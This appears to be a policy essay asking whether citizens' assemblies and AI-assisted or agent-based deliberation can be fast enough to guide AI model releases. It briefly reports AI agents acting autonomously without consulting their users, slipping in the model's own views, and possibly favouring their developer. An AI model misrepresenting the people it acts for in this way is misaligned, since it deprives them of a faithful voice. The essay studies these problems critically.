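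Members spent the first day with a professor and two national parliamentarians, learning how AI works and who governs it. On the second day they heard more experts and identified eight groups of issues. They cut these to five on the third day and set objectives for each. On the fourth day they drafted 20 proposals, debated them and approved the exact wording. The proposals include a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on AI providers whose products cause lasting job losses.

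The meetings spanned just over a fortnight, and the members had settled the wording by 16 November. The organisers' final report is dated February 2026, at least eleven weeks later. The report also covers the survey, which may explain some of the delay, but the members needed none of that time to deliberate.

The full process time is harder to give because EPFL does not say when it decided to hold the assembly. The process also never reached its end by the definition used here, because no public authority had committed to responding to the assembly. The organisers offer the proposals as a basis for academic and political debate.

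Snohomish's proposals were also more precise than the Swiss ones. Snohomish's members asked for audits at intervals based on each system's risk, while one of the Swiss proposals is to "encourage and rethink career transitions". This may be partly because the Swiss had two days fewer, but they also had to consider a whole country's AI policy, while Snohomish's members had only one county government to consider. Narrowing an assembly's remit probably saves more time than speeding up its timetable.

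### How far faster administration can help

Suppose that an assembly takes T days in total, and that a share h of this is people reading, listening, discussing and reconsidering. Everything else takes (1 − h)T days. If organisers make everything else s times faster and leave the human part alone, the new total is hT + (1 − h)T/s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speed-up:

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

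As s grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/h. If a tenth of the process is human thinking, software and extra staff cannot make the whole more than ten times faster. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

Suppose an assembly lasts 270 days, with 30 days of irreducible deliberation and 240 days of administration. Doubling the speed of administration would reduce the total to 150 days. Making administration ten times faster would reduce it to 54 days, a fifth of the original length. Making it a hundred times faster would reduce the total to about 32 days, nearly all of it deliberation, so organisers could save much more time only by shortening the deliberation itself.

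At 270 days, this assembly would take almost as long as four of the typical ten-week gaps between Anthropic's flagship models. At 54 days, it would fit into one gap with about two weeks to spare. It would also have fitted narrowly into the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, if someone had commissioned it at once. But OpenAI spent only 27 days on Astra, and 30 days of the assembly cannot be shortened, so it would not have finished in time even if the administration had been instant.

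The result depends heavily on which time counts as irreducible. Snohomish's members met on six days spread over 37 days. If all 37 days count as thinking time, h is about a tenth and the process could be at most ten times faster. If only the six meeting days count, the limit is about sixty times. Assemblies meet at weekends largely because members have jobs, though the sceptic could say that people also need the gaps to reflect and talk things over at home. The OECD suggests that employers should give paid leave for assemblies, as they do for criminal juries, and members could then meet on consecutive days. Six days in a row would have fitted into the Astra window if the members, the evidence and the remit had been ready.

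The formula also assumes that all administration can go ten times faster, which is optimistic. Tenders have legal deadlines, and public hearings may too. Recruitment also takes longer if organisers want a fair cross-section of people. Only about 10% of people answered EPFL's questionnaire, which EPFL attributes partly to short deadlines and partly to the technical subject. Short notice may also favour people who can easily rearrange their schedules.

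### Assemblies that already exist

Organisers can do much of the set-up before there is a decision to discuss. A standing assembly already has rules for who can put a question to it and who must answer. DemocracyNext says such an assembly can also have its own independent secretariat, so there is no need to hire an outside operator each time. By DemocracyNext's estimates for a new assembly, this could save up to four months. The secretariat would still have to frame each question and prepare evidence on it.

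Governments can get part of the benefit without a permanent body. The OECD suggests laws requiring an assembly under certain conditions, which would save the time spent arguing over whether to hold one. It also recommends giving organisers legal access to address databases. Switzerland's statistical office supplied EPFL with a sample, whereas Civic Genius had to combine voter files with tax records.

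A standing assembly might answer a new question in three or four weeks if preparing the evidence took one week, members met over two weekends, as in Switzerland, and the report was finished on the last day, as in Fort Collins. This estimate combines the fastest steps from different cases, and no single case included all of them. Even so, it is much shorter than the year Snohomish took.

A permanent assembly is not necessarily fast, however. Paris wrote a standing assembly into its city council's rules in 2021. In the 2023–24 cycle, members met politicians and civil servants in three workshops and turned 43 ideas about homelessness into 20 measures. The council passed the resulting bill in 2024. Some workshops ran over time because the participants disagreed. Chwalisz, an advocate of such assemblies, says that drafting together adds time but reduces the time officials need to review the recommendations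 and respond. Paris used its assembly to produce a bill the council would pass, rather than to answer a question within a month.

A cheaper option is a pre-recruited panel, a pool of people drawn by lottery who have agreed to come when called. A government could recruit several hundred people this year and call up a balanced group of 40 when a developer reports a dangerous capability. The main risk is that people drop out. In Snohomish, eight of the 40 members dropped out before or on the first day and another three over the next five weeks. A pool that waits a year for its first meeting could lose more.

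Those who stay may also be less typical of the public. In the Swiss case, 49% of those who volunteered for four days had a university-level education, compared with 44% of everyone who answered the questionnaire, and a smaller share of the volunteers were on the political right. The final lottery lowered the share with a university-level education to 37.5%, so organisers can correct some of this imbalance. Regularly replacing part of the pool would also help with drop-outs.

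Standing members would also save time because they would not have to learn what a language model is each time a new question came up. Mead thought that Snohomish's members probably knew more about AI after their briefings than any of the councillors who would vote on their proposals. But the more members learn, the less they resemble the people they represent, and a company with a model to release would know whom to lobby. Short terms reduce both problems but mean teaching new members more often.

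### What gets lost when meetings are shorter

Even 40 hours was not enough for everyone in Snohomish. One member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote recommendations on this in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix. The director of Civic Genius replied that the facilitators had to protect people's time and concentrate on what the county controls. With a shorter timetable, organisers would have to exclude more topics, which would give whoever sets the remit more influence over the result.

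Canada's experience suggests that some parts of deliberation are easier to shorten than others. A national assembly on harmful online content planned to meet in person for six days in 2020, but held 32 online sessions instead because of the pandemic. Its chair, Peter MacLeod, writes in the collection by Barry and colleagues that members had little informal contact and that some struggled with the technology or tired of video calls. The organisers shortened the sessions and let members take in expert testimony in their own time. A year later, the next assembly held its early discussions online and met in person to deepen the deliberation and finalise its recommendations. MacLeod describes a change of format rather than a cut in hours, and he is judging his own project. Still, it seems that members can do some of the learning at home, while the later discussions are harder to move online.

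Deliberative polls show that people can change their minds in a single weekend, but participants only answer questions that somebody else has written. Snohomish's members had to write their text from scratch and agree on every word. An authority in a hurry could save most of the drafting time by asking an assembly to choose between finished release plans, but members could then choose only from the plans they were given, as voters do with a ballot paper.

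None of these cases isolates the effect of length, because nobody held the same assembly twice with different amounts of time. A proper test would give similar groups the same question and evidence, assign them at random to two, four or eight days, and compare what they learned, what they recommended and whether they still agreed with their recommendations months later. The OECD's four-day minimum is not based on such an experiment. It is reasonable guidance for planning an assembly, but a government with only three days can't use it to judge whether deliberating would be worse than not asking the public at all.

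## Using AI to help people deliberate faster

AI can clearly help an assembly's organisers, since software can sort thousands of written answers in minutes. Premise 2 depends on whether AI can also reduce the hours members spend without losing what they gain from them. Researchers have tested two systems in enough detail to show how the time is spent.

### From open answers to policy in two weeks

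*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a project for OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme that used collective dialogues to write rules for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. Each set of rules took about two weeks.

They began with a dialogue on Remesh among 250 to 300 Americans, recruited online to match the census. Participants read background material, answered questions, and voted on one another's answers by saying whether they agreed with an answer or which of two they preferred. If 300 people each give an answer, one question has 90,000 possible votes, so Remesh's statistical model had to estimate most of them.

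The software then looked for answers that every demographic group could support, scoring each answer by its lowest level of agreement in any group. In the vaccine dialogue, one question was what an AI should do when experts disagree. One participant suggested giving people all the available information and referring them to the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency. Another wanted the AI to avoid the topic and leave it to professionals. Both answers had 55% support overall, but the first had only 46% in the youngest group, while the second had at least 51% in every age, gender and religious group. The second would therefore rank higher if the score used only those groups.

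GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, summarised the top answers and drafted rules from them. For each rule, the software found the most closely related answer and estimated how well that answer justified the rule. The organisers picked rules from the list by hand. Experts they found through their own contacts improved the draft, and a second group of 250 to 300 people commented on it. Finally, 1,000 people voted on each rule and on the policy as a whole. Overall support was between 75% and 81%, and support was at least 70% in every demographic group. Under one of the medical rules, the AI should not suggest that users may be dying, except when urging them to call emergency services.

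The two-week process would have fitted easily into the 27 days that OpenAI spent on Astra. But it was quick largely because the software combined small contributions from many people, rather than fitting an assembly's work into two weeks. Recruiting 1,500 or 1,600 people cost about $10,000 per run, at $12 to $15 an hour, so the average participant can have spent only about half an hour on it, compared with about 40 hours for each member of the Snohomish assembly.

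It is unclear how much people reconsidered in half an hour. Konya and colleagues asked participants before and after the first two dialogues whether the public had useful insights into how AI should answer difficult questions, and each time more people said yes afterwards. In the third dialogue, support for the policy rose after people had rated its individual rules. This is weak evidence that people reconsidered, because there was no comparison group and the question in the first two dialogues was about the public's competence rather than about vaccines or war. The researchers also say the process suits only issues that people can learn about quickly. Most people have some experience of medical advice, but very few know how to judge whether a model that can break into computer systems is safe to release.

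### The Habermas Machine

There is better evidence of people changing their minds from an experiment by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, trained an AI mediator and named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Participants never speak to one another. The machine collects their views privately, like a mediator going from room to room:

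1. Each person in a group of about five spends five minutes writing a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate statements for the group, for example 32 of them.
3. A second model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes and shows people the leading candidates.
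5. People rank those statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The machine writes revised statements that take account of the criticisms. People rank these too, then choose between the best revision and the original winner.

The second model votes on people's behalf, but only to draw up a shortlist. Under its counting rule, a statement wins if it would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. Suppose five people rank three statements. Two people rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, C, A. Only one person puts B first, but B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so it wins. The rule therefore favours compromises. It also stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes all the candidates.

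The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received some training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs who had no chance to revise their statements after criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

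The researchers also measured agreement within groups by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's. This gap grew by about eight percentage points on average, equivalent to a large group moving from a 60–40 split to 64–36. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not rise when people only read and rated each other's opinions, so the mediation seems to have contributed. AI may not have been necessary, because there was a similar shift in rounds that the human mediator won.

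Each question took a group about 15 minutes. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. But participants spent most of the time reading, writing and ranking, and *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a faster mediator doesn't reduce that time. The machine would save far more time in a group of 1,000, because no human could combine that many opinions, but Tessler and colleagues tested groups of no more than five.

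They also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of the nine. For instance, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. Three hours is very little time for nine questions, but the assembly left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that took up much of the time in Snohomish and Switzerland.

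### Larger groups and quicker learning

Several of the same researchers returned to the problem of scale in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* They suggest dividing 1,000 people among 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would produce a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for everyone. If each stage took 15 minutes, as in the experiment, one question would take 45 minutes. They have not yet tested this, and they warn that a statement acceptable to a very large group might be short and bland. A view left out of a table's statement would also have little chance of returning later.

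The follow-up contains no new experiment. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a different question, whether people accept decisions they dislike. An AI interviewer gathered personal experiences of policy issues, and a display showed these alongside predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment, all 181 participants encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences, and using the display made the process seem more legitimate to them.

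AI facilitation may put other people off before they start. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, particularly if they were sceptical of AI. They had not seen what such a tool produces, and some might change their minds if they did. Still, a deliberation about AI is likely to give the wrong answer if it drives away AI sceptics. Neither study repeated the comparison with human mediators, so neither shows whether the 56% result would hold up elsewhere. The Habermas Machine used a language model from 2022, and today's models would probably write better statements.

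AI may shorten the human part of the process most by helping people learn. A participant who doesn't understand a safety test could ask a chatbot at once, instead of waiting for the next session with an expert. Simpler language would help too. Sharoff reports on iDem, a European project that develops tools for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. The project found that at least 92% of the sentences in a set of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. Its software replaces a phrase such as "life expectancy at birth" with a plain statement of how long babies born in a given period were expected to live.

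Members of the Snohomish assembly spent much of their first weekend questioning experts. If better explanations halved that time, a six-day assembly might take five. But Weinberg warns that if an AI tailors background material to each person, people in the same discussion may argue from different facts. Organisers could reduce this risk by giving everyone the same evidence and letting the AI explain only what is in it.

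### Interviewing 81,000 people in a week

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude about their hopes and fears for AI. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week, in 70 languages. Claude asked a fixed set of questions, followed up based on the answers, and then sorted the interviews into categories. The most common hope, at 19%, was to do better or more meaningful work. The most common worry, at 27%, was that AI is unreliable.

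The follow-up questions gave people some chance to think. Many began by talking about productivity, but when Claude asked what that would make possible, they said they wanted more time with their families. A tick-box questionnaire would miss this kind of reflection.

Collecting these answers was not deliberation, because the interviewees did not study the same evidence or hear one another's reasons, and nobody asked them to reach a joint judgment. For example, someone who wanted AI to take over routine work never had to answer a writer whose employer had replaced her with AI. Anthropic could make the exercise deliberative by sending people the strongest opposing answers and evidence about a specific decision, then interviewing them again. That might add only a week or two, although many people would probably not return for a second interview.

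The interviewees were also all Claude users who had chosen to take part. About 22% of them raised jobs or the economy as a concern. At about the same time, Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey of 51,993 people, weighted to match the US population, in which 64% were worried about AI taking jobs. The figures are not directly comparable, because the survey showed people a list of possible harms and covered only the US. But they show how much the apparent will of the public can depend on whom a company asks and how.

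### Whose views go missing

Large groups need software to summarise what people say, but the summaries may be biased. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, cites a comparison by The Economist of 25 leading AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models often had more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any society. If such a model summarised the world's opinions, the summary might be skewed towards the model's values.

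Landemore, who wants AI companies to consult the public worldwide, suggests using several models in dialogue and publishing separate results for each region, which would show where people disagree. Using several models helps less if they all lean the same way, as The Economist's comparison suggests they often do. The Habermas Machine offers some protection against slant because people vote on the statements it writes, though they can't choose a statement it hasn't generated. Tessler and colleagues also found no clear link between any slant in its statements and the direction in which opinions moved.

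AI summaries can leave out minority views even when the model is not biased towards any viewpoint. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising 3,000 opinions, 300 on each of ten questions. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, and the order of the opinions affected the results. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that how well a summary covers a passage depends on where the passage comes in the text, and that models may represent speakers of less common languages less faithfully. It also found that summarising in stages reduces the effect of a passage's place in the text, which is a point in favour of the virtual tables.

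The Habermas Machine had the opposite bias. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view, and the first statements gave it the same weight. That weight rose to 36% after people criticised the first draft, probably because dissenters could read the draft and object, whereas the people whose opinions the 18 models summarised could not. Sending a draft back to participants may therefore be the best protection for minorities, but it takes more of their time, and organisers in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

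Objecting is also easier for people who write well. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who use non-standard English or other languages, so their simulated votes could go to the wrong statements. Sharoff thinks AI could help by turning a personal story into the structured argument officials expect. A parent's account of a child's dealings with a chatbot might then count as evidence. But the parent should approve the new version, because details an official finds irrelevant may be what the parent most wanted to say.

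### Checking how the result was reached

Someone who spends an hour writing an answer may want to know how it was used. When an AI condenses thousands of answers into five pages, Weinberg says, neither participants nor organisers can easily tell whether it has hidden a disagreement or invented a consensus. The problem is worse if a company runs the software used to discuss its own product. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

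Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, argues that organisers should often prefer simpler algorithms, even if they work less well, because people should be able to repeat the computation behind a democratic result. Nobody can do this in practice for a large language model, which may have trillions of parameters, so nobody can properly justify its output to the people affected. Grossi would still use such models for translation, or for frequent, low-stakes decisions.

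One of the simpler methods is to select statements that participants have written themselves. Suppose ten people have proposed three statements, and there is room to publish two. Eight people approve of both A and B, and the other two approve only of C. One rule is to give as many people as possible at least one statement they approve of. A and B do this for eight people and A and C for all ten, so the rule selects A and C. Another rule scores each pair by adding up one point for the first statement a person approves of and half a point for the second. A and B then score 8 × 1.5 = 12 and A and C score 10, so this rule selects A and B. The first rule protects small minorities, and the second is closer to proportional representation. Anyone can check the sums and argue about which rule is fairer.

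Grossi also objects to filling in votes that people never cast, because it attributes opinions to them that they did not express. Polis fills in the average vote, and Remesh uses a more elaborate model. Konya and colleagues used estimated votes to help decide which ideas went into the draft rules, though 1,000 people then voted on the finished text.

That final vote partly answers Grossi. People may not need to follow every step of the drafting if they can reject the result, much as members of parliament vote on bills that lawyers have written. Simple selection also can't produce a compromise that no participant thought of. But a vote on the final text doesn't reveal what the AI left out, so someone has to check for that. Weinberg suggests showing people how the software classified their contributions and letting them report mistakes. For a decision as serious as whether to release a dangerous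 model, organisers could let AI draft the options, publish the original answers next to them, and decide between the options by a vote count that anyone can repeat.

The organisers would still make other choices, such as what background material to provide and which of the AI's draft rules to keep. For *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the ten teams that OpenAI funded and concluded that the projects shared assumptions the teams seldom stated. Moats and Ganguly want other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

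### Agreement that comes too easily

Software that searches for agreement will usually find some, but people may agree with a statement because doing so doesn't require them to give anything up. In the vaccine dialogue, 55% agreed that an AI should give people all the available information, and 55% agreed that it should avoid the topic. If those estimates are right, at least 10% of participants agreed with both, although no AI could do both.

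The same could easily happen with a powerful new model. Nearly everyone would agree that a company should test it thoroughly and that hospitals should have useful technology quickly. Agreement on those points does little to settle whether to delay a model for three months when it could help doctors now but might also help criminals. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process does not directly handle issues that need a decision but lack consensus. For these, they suggest ranking the answers by the number of people who approve of each.

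Some critics think aiming for consensus is a mistake. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around consensus, and that a machine built to maximise agreement may undermine people's freedom to reason for themselves. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement instead of a single view, and that people may endorse it because it describes their differences fairly. This is a good defence of the Habermas Machine as a way to understand a dispute, but a company could not tell from such a statement whether to release its model.

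Organisers can test whether people really agree by asking them to choose between options with stated drawbacks. For example, they could ask whether to release an AI model now, release it to hospitals first, or wait three months for more tests, with an estimate of who would gain or suffer under each plan. AI can prepare those options quickly. Participants would then need time to question the estimates and hear from people who would lose out, and some might withdraw their support for a statement they had approved an hour earlier.

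## Letting AI agents deliberate on people's behalf

If AI agents read, thought and answered for people, each person might only need to give a short interview, and a thousand agents could discuss a model's release overnight. In the formula for speeding up an assembly, h would fall almost to zero. Whether this refutes premise 2 depends on how much of deliberation remains when people don't take part themselves.

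Researchers use AI agents for three different jobs, and each has its own test of success:

- A representative agent acts for one particular person, using views that person has stated. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, count it as a good representative if the group's outcome is equivalent to the one it would have reached with the person taking part.
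- A simulated public is a set of invented people, or personas, whose ages, education and so on match a population. It succeeds if its opinions match the population's.
- A forecast predicts what a real assembly would conclude. It succeeds if the assembly then concludes that.

Only a representative agent has a principal, meaning a person it acts for, who can object to what it does.

### Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. By May 2026, it had accumulated 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, according to its developers' report, *Habermolt*.

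The agent first interviews its user and keeps notes. If the user sends it to a particular deliberation, it interviews them about that topic before taking part. The user can also let it run alone, and it then checks the open deliberations at intervals they have set, joins those its notes seem to cover, and submits an opinion without asking them. Agents also rank a list of possible group statements and can add their own. The site picks the winning statement by the same kind of head-to-head comparison that the Habermas Machine uses.

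Deliberations have no fixed end, and the site recounts whenever an agent or user changes something. Once a week it emails users about something their agent has done, prioritizing actions that seem likely to misrepresent them. Users can then edit or withdraw the contribution.

Agents running alone wrote more uniform opinions than agents that had just interviewed their users about the topic. The average similarity between opinions within a deliberation was 0.745 when agents ran alone and 0.649 after topic interviews, where 1 is the maximum. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that agents often use the language model's own view where they lack information about their users.

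The winning statements were also vague. Two language models rated how easy they were to act on, giving them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5, where 2 means a direction without specifics. A statement that named a deadline or a responsible body was easier to act on, but fewer agents would recognise it as their own position.

Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted, or they may never have looked at it.

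### Agents that divide a safety budget

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), a team from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested representative agents on AI policy in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Besides speed, they see an advantage in agents being able to discuss private information that a company cannot share with the public. For example, an agent could have read about the software flaws that Mythos Preview found while they were still unfixed. But the person it represents could not then check its reasons.

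Each agent interviews the person it represents and then discusses the policy with other agents, one message each per round, while a separate "Policy Writer" agent revises a draft. The researchers first ran 1,000 deliberations on behalf of simulated people about how to govern swarms of AI agents. Every deliberation ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, so the researchers switched to dividing a fixed budget among four AI safety priorities, a task in which people cannot all have what they want.

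They ran 5,947 of these deliberations, again with simulated principals, and measured each principal's influence by how close the final budget was to the one that principal wanted. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the percentage shares in the two budgets. If a principal wanted to split the budget 40–30–20–10 and the group settled on four equal shares, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the score is 80.

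Principals had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence if their agents spoke later. People who learned this could tell their agents to write at length and cooperate less, and others would then have to do the same or lose influence. In the human experiment that followed, participants with less cooperative agents were more enthusiastic about being represented by an agent.

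That experiment involved 746 Americans, who each tried three processes in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Their average satisfaction scores were 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10, respectively. Anthis and colleagues say the agents closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and taking part in person, but that figure comes from a separate questionnaire, and on the ten-point scale the agents closed just over half.

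Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt it had been "steamrolled". These responses show whether people liked the process and felt represented. They don't show that the agents reached the budget a group of people would have agreed on, because no discussion included more than one human. When asked to imagine a discussion with other people, participants split evenly on whether they would prefer it to using an agent.

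### Simulated publics compared with real ones

A 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea provides a direct comparison for simulated publics and forecasts. The poll was on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Before participants received any information, 57% of those who chose a side wanted to resume construction. The figure was 59% after they had studied the issue and still 59% after a three-day session together.

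Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, built 498 agents from real respondents' survey records, including their age, occupation and party, and ran the exercise with six language models. Initial support for construction ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After three rounds of discussion, all six simulated panels had a majority for halting it, so a government that relied on any of them would have expected the opposite of the real panel's recommendation. All six models gave the correct result when the researchers asked for it directly, so the error was not simply due to missing information.

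The simulation lacked the real event's experts and moderators, and the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes. But the agents also had trouble with ordinary survey questions. When Jang and colleagues gave eight policy questions to 640 Korean personas, the main model's answers differed from those of real demographic groups by an average of 29 percentage points. Where one real group favoured a policy more than another group did, the personas reproduced the direction of the difference in only 49 of 110 comparisons, no better than chance.

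A good representative has to keep to the views of the person it represents but still take account of good arguments. The agents showed little sign of persuading one another. A third to a half of them changed sides during a discussion, but the groups ended in nearly the same place when the researchers hid the other agents' messages from each agent. A one-line reminder of their starting position made agents change sides far less often. They therefore tended either to drift towards the model's preferred answer or to keep the position their instructions gave them.

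Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the initial answers of people in 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. The agents reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had, and their agreement did not predict whether they were right.

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) examined whether discussion makes agents' reasoning more coherent, using 1,980 runs on topics from 12 citizens' assemblies. Members rate a list of reasons and rank a list of policies before and after deliberating. For each pair of members, one correlation measures their agreement on the reasons and another their agreement on the policies. The coherence index is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations. It is high when members who share reasons also share conclusions,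 and members who disagree can still score well if their different conclusions follow from different reasons.

In human assemblies, the index rose by about 0.10, meaning the average gap shrank by 0.05. With detailed instructions, the agents' index rose by only 0.03, although their discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones. They did best on a practical question about a bridge and got worse on contested ones such as Swiss healthcare reform. They also started only a third as diverse as a human group. Giving them personas based on real participants' opinions made them more diverse than people but did not raise the index. The models dated from late 2025, and newer ones might do better, though Jang and colleagues' six included OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

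### Is a forecast of consent enough?

Better models may correct these errors. The main objection to agents would apply even if they were accurate:

1. Deliberation is valuable partly because people hear one another and may change their minds, which gives even the losers some reason to accept the result as their own.
2. When an agent changes its position, its principal has heard nobody and reconsidered nothing.
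3. The agent's final position is therefore, at best, an accurate forecast of what its principal would have accepted.
4. A forecast that people would consent does not have the authority of their consent.

Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue for much of this case in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They object that such systems treat preferences as fixed, and they think that seeing a question from an opponent's point of view is valuable in its own right. Premise 4 is familiar from daily life, where a neighbour who correctly guesses that you would lend her your car still has to ask.

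Someone who values deliberation only because it leads to better decisions can reject premise 1. An accurate forecast might be enough for that person, but the Korean results suggest that no such forecast is available yet.

Premise 2 is slightly too strong, because people can reconsider without being in the discussion. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people's own preferred budgets moved by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent discussed the budget for them, compared with 15.4 when they took part. But the interview may have caused some of the change, and some may be noise, since nobody answered twice with nothing in between.

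The best reply is to premise 3. People often authorise others to make choices for them. Someone who grants a power of attorney may have to live with a contract she never read, and voters live with compromises their representatives make. If a person knowingly authorises an agent to settle a stated question within stated limits, she has consented to the procedure, and the result is more than a forecast. This reply is weaker when a Habermolt agent chooses its own topics, and it doesn't apply to a simulated public, because nobody authorised the personas.

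Romania's government came close to claiming such authority in 2023, when the prime minister introduced ION, an AI adviser whose job was to represent the Romanian people. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels, writing in the collection by Barry and colleagues, say it combined messages citizens had submitted with data mined from Facebook, where 9.9 million Romanians had accounts. ION's website has since gone offline. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, would require that people help design and check any simulation of them and have a formal way to contest it.

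### Ratification, drafts and audits

Asking the principals to ratify the result can turn a forecast into consent if they actively approve it, but not if organisers treat silence as approval. Lazar and Manuali also point out that people may ratify a statement even when they would have preferred another. A principal who clicks "approve" has consented but may not have deliberated. To do both, she would need to read the strongest case against the proposal and have a chance to change it, which would take up much of the time the agents saved.

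Another reply is to use agents only for drafts or for frequent, low-stakes decisions. This seems right for drafts. Jang and colleagues found that their agents produced varied arguments on both sides, so an assembly could use such agents to find objections that its briefing papers had missed. However, the study did not test whether the arguments covered what real people would raise. Barry and Gubbels would restrict simulated deliberation further, to research and training. They worry that people, who learn to govern themselves by taking part, cannot learn this if software takes part for them.

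For minor decisions, such as how a chatbot should handle a common type of question, a wrong forecast does little harm and the developer can reverse the decision. Few people would join an assembly on each one, so the alternative is probably no public input. But someone has to judge which decisions are minor, and a developer has an incentive to classify too many that way.

Organisers could also audit agents by putting a random sample of their decisions to live panels. This would make the agents' forecasts of people's views more trustworthy, although people still wouldn't have consented to the decisions. If the panels agreed with the agents in 45 of 50 cases, that would be good evidence about routine decisions, but it wouldn't show whether the next one was among the 10% that people would reject. The evidence would be weaker for an unprecedented decision, such as releasing the first model with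 a new dangerous ability, because the sample would contain nothing like it.

Agents are therefore still useful for drafting and, with audits, for small, reversible decisions. For a major release, they avoid the time limit in premise 2 mostly by sacrificing what the limit was meant to protect.

### A compromise rejected a week later

Suppose a nurse tells her AI agent that she worries about dangerous AI models but wants hospitals to have useful ones. A company asks a thousand agents whether to release a new model. Her agent accepts a compromise in which hospitals get the model now and everyone else gets it in three months. A week later, she reads the result and rejects it.

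If the agent misunderstood her, it never had her consent, and the organisers should withdraw its vote and recount. If it represented her correctly and she has since changed her mind, there is a stronger case for keeping the vote, because members of a human assembly also change their minds afterwards. But she may never have considered the choice between hospitals now and nobody yet, in which case she had no earlier view for the agent to represent. In a human assembly, she would have formed one during the discussion.

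Habermolt's software cannot tell whether a user's correction reflects a misunderstanding or a change of mind, so its developers suggest asking the user. If the nurse's correction is added to her agent's notes, it affects future deliberations, but she would still have to find and fix each similar contribution the agent has already made, and an active agent could have made dozens.

The company could instead treat the agents' result as provisional and give principals a week to respond. If the nurse objects, the company can change its plan before acting on it. Once it has acted, it could still withdraw a hosted model but not published weights. A decision by agents to publish weights should therefore have no effect until people have ratified it.

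Many principals might not respond. The organisers could count them as abstaining, but a few enthusiasts might then decide for everyone. It would be better to draw 100 of the thousand principals by lottery, pay them to study the proposal and give them the power to reject it, though that would mean convening a small human assembly.

### When the developer's own model represents the public

The nurse's position would be worse if her agent ran on a model made by the company whose release she was judging. The company would have trained the software that interviews her, selects what to note down, argues for her and drafts the result. A slight slant at each step could affect the outcome even if the software never made a false statement that she could catch.

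Researchers have not shown that models favour their makers in such deliberations, but the choice of model does affect how much influence an agent has. In the simulated budget discussions, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on four other companies' models, and those running on Mistral's model had the least. In the experiment with 746 people, both the representatives and the Policy Writer ran on Google's Gemini. The topics were general safety priorities, so Google had less at stake than it would in a decision about releasing Gemini.

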